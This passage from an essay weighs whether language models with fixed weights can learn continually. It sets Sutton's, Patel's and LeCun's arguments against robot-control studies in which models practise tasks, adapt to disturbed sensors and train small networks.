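Sutton takes a harder line in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they "will not change" if something unexpected happens. He also thinks they have no real goal, and that without one there is no right or wrong thing to say.

Patel answered that models do change course within a conversation, for instance when they abandon a bad approach to a maths problem. The model that repaired brew.py did the same when its first fix failed. Sutton is right that this did not change the model itself, so it could try the same failed fix again the next day.

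Sutton's point about right and wrong applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks, where a proof checker or an automatic test determines whether the model succeeded. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that this is training on "ground truth", and that it would not have worked if the model had not first learned by imitation.

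A rough calculation supports Patel. Suppose the line that fixed brew.py is 15 tokens long. A network choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write that line about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts, so it would practically never earn a reward to learn from. A model that has read a lot of code needs only a few attempts.

Sutton doesn't accept maths as a model for the rest of the world, because a mathematician works out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of a physical action have to be learned. Software falls somewhere in between, because test results come from running the program, but programs behave far more predictably than physical objects.

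Sutton grants that human knowledge could in principle be a good starting point. In practice, he says, researchers who start there become attached to it, and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger. Patel replies that AlphaGo was already better than any human player. His reply is enough to defend the thesis on this point, because the thesis concerns whether a language model in a loop could become generally intelligent, not whether this is the best way to get there.

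Sutton's big world hypothesis is a better argument. It holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, so nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to find out what the company's customers like. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, co-founder of Sutton's company Oak Lab, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To generate artificial training data for it, someone would first have to know what the data should look like, whereas the drone could find out by flying.

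The interviewer objected that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers kept correcting those simulators when they differed from real roads, and that the system should make those corrections itself. This is a convincing reason to keep taking in new facts, as with the unlabelled jars of sugar and salt, but it doesn't show whether the facts must go into the weights.

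### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, whose formula for compounding errors came up earlier, also thinks that language models learn from the wrong data. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he compared the amount of text a language model reads with what a child sees. About 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerves at about 20 million bytes a second:

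16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that we learn most of what we know about the physical world by observing it, and that a system trained only on text can't catch up.

He proposes building a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will change:

next state = f(present state, action)

The system chooses what to do by trying out sequences of actions in this model and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. Engineers have long planned the paths of rockets this way with equations they wrote themselves, but LeCun wants the network to learn the equations from video and other sensory data. Predicting every pixel would not work, because nobody can say where each ripple will be when coffee hits a mug. His networks instead turn each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, which can leave out the ripples,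 and predict the next list. He calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

The byte comparison is weak evidence. Most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and people born blind receive none of it yet are generally intelligent, though they do have touch and hearing. A better argument is that the formula takes the action as an input, so the network learns what would happen if the robot pushed the mug at the rim instead of the base. Text contains this information only where somebody has tried the action and described the result.

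Sutton also wants agents to learn a model of what their actions do. But LeCun would use reinforcement learning as little as possible, because it needs so many attempts. Patel's follow-up gives one reason: a model that receives only a final mark learns very little from each attempt. If the chance of success is *p*, learning whether the attempt succeeded provides, on average, this many bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

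A success-or-failure signal provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when half the attempts succeed, and about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. During the same attempt, the robot's sensors may produce thousands of numbers, and a world model can learn from all of them.

A wrapper could still offer the language model a world model as a tool for predicting what each plan would lead to, the job that Leo Gao's 2020 proposal gave to GPT-3. A text-only model could use this tool if the predictions came back as words or numbers. The combined system would then depend on a part that had learned from sensory data.

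### Notes instead of new weights

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, bases the case for continual learning on office work rather than robots. After perhaps a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast, Patel rated language models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying a transcript, and they didn't improve with use. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after Patel had rewritten about four paragraphs, but the model lost that understanding when the session ended.

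Patel compares relying on notes to a way of teaching the saxophone in which no student would ever learn to play. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker.

The comparison is a little unfair, because every new student is a beginner, while a language model starts each session with everything it learned in training. It is more like an experienced musician who can't form new memories and reads notes about the concert hall before going on stage. Such notes work well for facts about the hall but badly for teaching a skill the musician never had.

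Notes can also correct some of a robot's errors, but perhaps not others. In the tests by Espinola and colleagues, the gripper covered only about two-thirds of the distance the model asked for, and a one-line note could tell the model to ask for 50% more. How hard to squeeze a peach depends on its ripeness, size and surface, and written notes may teach this skill little better than they would teach someone to play the saxophone.

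A robot quickly fills the model's current input. If each picture uses 384 tokens, as in DeepSeek's service, a robot taking one picture a second uses a million tokens in 43 minutes. An eight-hour shift would need about 11 million, so the wrapper has to discard or summarise most of that. Patel noticed that Claude Code, a coding tool that summarises long sessions, would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

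The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long inputs and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but it only sketches, without testing, how to train models to use them well. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still holds that an AI that can only leave itself notes will not do whole jobs as well as a person.

Updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training undoes earlier learning. For example, a network might multiply every distance by a single weight before sending it to a gripper. One robot's gripper stops short, and training on that robot moves the weight to 1.5. If the network then trains only on a robot with an accurate gripper, the weight returns to 1, and the first robot misses again. A real network has billions of weights, but different skills share enough of them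 that the same thing happens to a lesser degree. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, people who try to update a model while it is in use usually either run into this problem or have so little useful data that they can make only tiny changes. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop.

### What fixed models learn from practice

The robot studies show how far a model can get without any change to its weights. Berman and colleagues let models try the simple control tasks several times, with their earlier attempts still in the input. On tasks where an attempt ends by itself, such as balancing a pendulum, old and new Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, on average. The newer models' advantage came mostly on later attempts. Mythos Preview was an exception, and often balanced the pendulum well the first time.

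Berman and colleagues attribute this to learning from failed attempts, but they compared the average first attempt with the average best one. Any system whose results vary would show a gain on that comparison, even without learning. For example, the first roll of a die averages 3.5, and the best of five rolls averages 5.4. But luck would have helped the older models too, so it probably doesn't explain why the newer ones gained so much more.

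They also tested how much of a long run the models use. In the kitchen tasks, they kept only the first ten turns and either the latest twelve or the latest six in the input. The first turn had to stay because models without it forgot basic conventions and got stuck in loops. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models did better. Berman and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.6 had been picking up useful habits during the run, that Mythos Preview had them from the start, and that old material had confused the weaker models. In any case, most of these models were not building up an understanding of the task over hundreds of steps.

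Practice on the hallway courses, where the robot had no camera, had equally limited effects. Mythos Preview did well on the short course after seeing one practice run, while the Opus models needed several. Twenty runs were not enough for the long course, so the models seem to have learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

Zhang and colleagues tried showing Astra how to do a task. They took 34 RoboDojo tasks with ten arrangements of the objects each, and put one successful demonstration of the same task, with the objects arranged differently, into the model's input:

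| What Astra received | Successes (of 340) | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstration | 78 | 22.9% |
| Pictures and gripper positions | 61 | 17.9% |
| A description in words | 44 | 12.9% |

Each test used the same 340 cases, so we can compare the results case by case. The demonstration with pictures turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in fourteen, so it is uncertain whether the pictures did harm. The written description turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, a split very unlikely to arise by chance.

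Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the other arrangement, or that it already understood the tasks but lacked precision, which an example doesn't provide. They tested neither explanation. A demonstration did raise Astra's score on the same benchmark with the wrapper that Guo and colleagues built, so how the wrapper presents an example evidently matters a lot.

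Astra was better at adjusting to its own results. Zhang and colleagues chose eight arrangements of a pick-up task that it had already solved, then interfered with its cameras or its movements without explaining what they had done:

| Interference | Successes (of 8) |
| --- | --- |
| Pictures upside down | 8 |
| Pictures mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
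| Every move off by about 10 cm, in a random direction | 3 |
| Signs of all coordinates reversed | 4 |

In one run with reversed coordinates, Astra tried to move towards a pair of scissors but saw the near edge of the table. It then noted that "the forward/back estimate was reversed", and it eventually picked up the scissors. Astra may have had a hint, because the description of its command listed the allowed heights as negative numbers. The samples are also small, and some of the successes may come from trying again. Each run began with no memory of the others, so Astra would have had to discover the reversed coordinates every time.

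### Training as one more command

A language model with fixed weights can still train another network. In one part of the tests by Berman and colleagues, the language model designed a small network of at most 200,000 parameters, chose the rewards and started the training. The network then practised in up to 32 copies of the simulator at once. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best controllers for the legged robots. But on the simple devices, nearly all the models did better by writing a Python program instead.

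Astra did something similar with a simulated piano. Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that sends 45 joint commands, 20 times a second, to two robotic hands. Astra improved the program through repeated trials without seeing a solution. The skill is in the code, so Astra would not have to remember how it developed the program.

The next step is to let a model train itself. Patel suggests giving it a command that starts further training on examples it selects, so that it learns to teach itself whatever doesn't fit into its input. The simplest version, training on everything the model observes, reportedly works badly. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that if such a system did work, the learning would come from the program that collects the data and runs the training, not from having imitated human text. That is a fair objection to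 attributing all of the learning to imitation. But a wrapper can offer training as a command, just as it offers a way to run tests, and a model that uses the command well is still making a lasting change to itself by writing text.

People close to the problem disagree about how soon continual learning will work. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that it is easier than it seems, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any office work. An essay published by the Dwarkesh Podcast that December predicts early versions soon, followed by another five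 to ten years of gradual progress.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also treats AI companies' spending as evidence that models will not soon learn on the job as people do. The companies pay for large numbers of practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This would be a waste of money if models could soon learn such things on the job. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company might pay for Excel lessons simply to have a better product to sell in the meantime.
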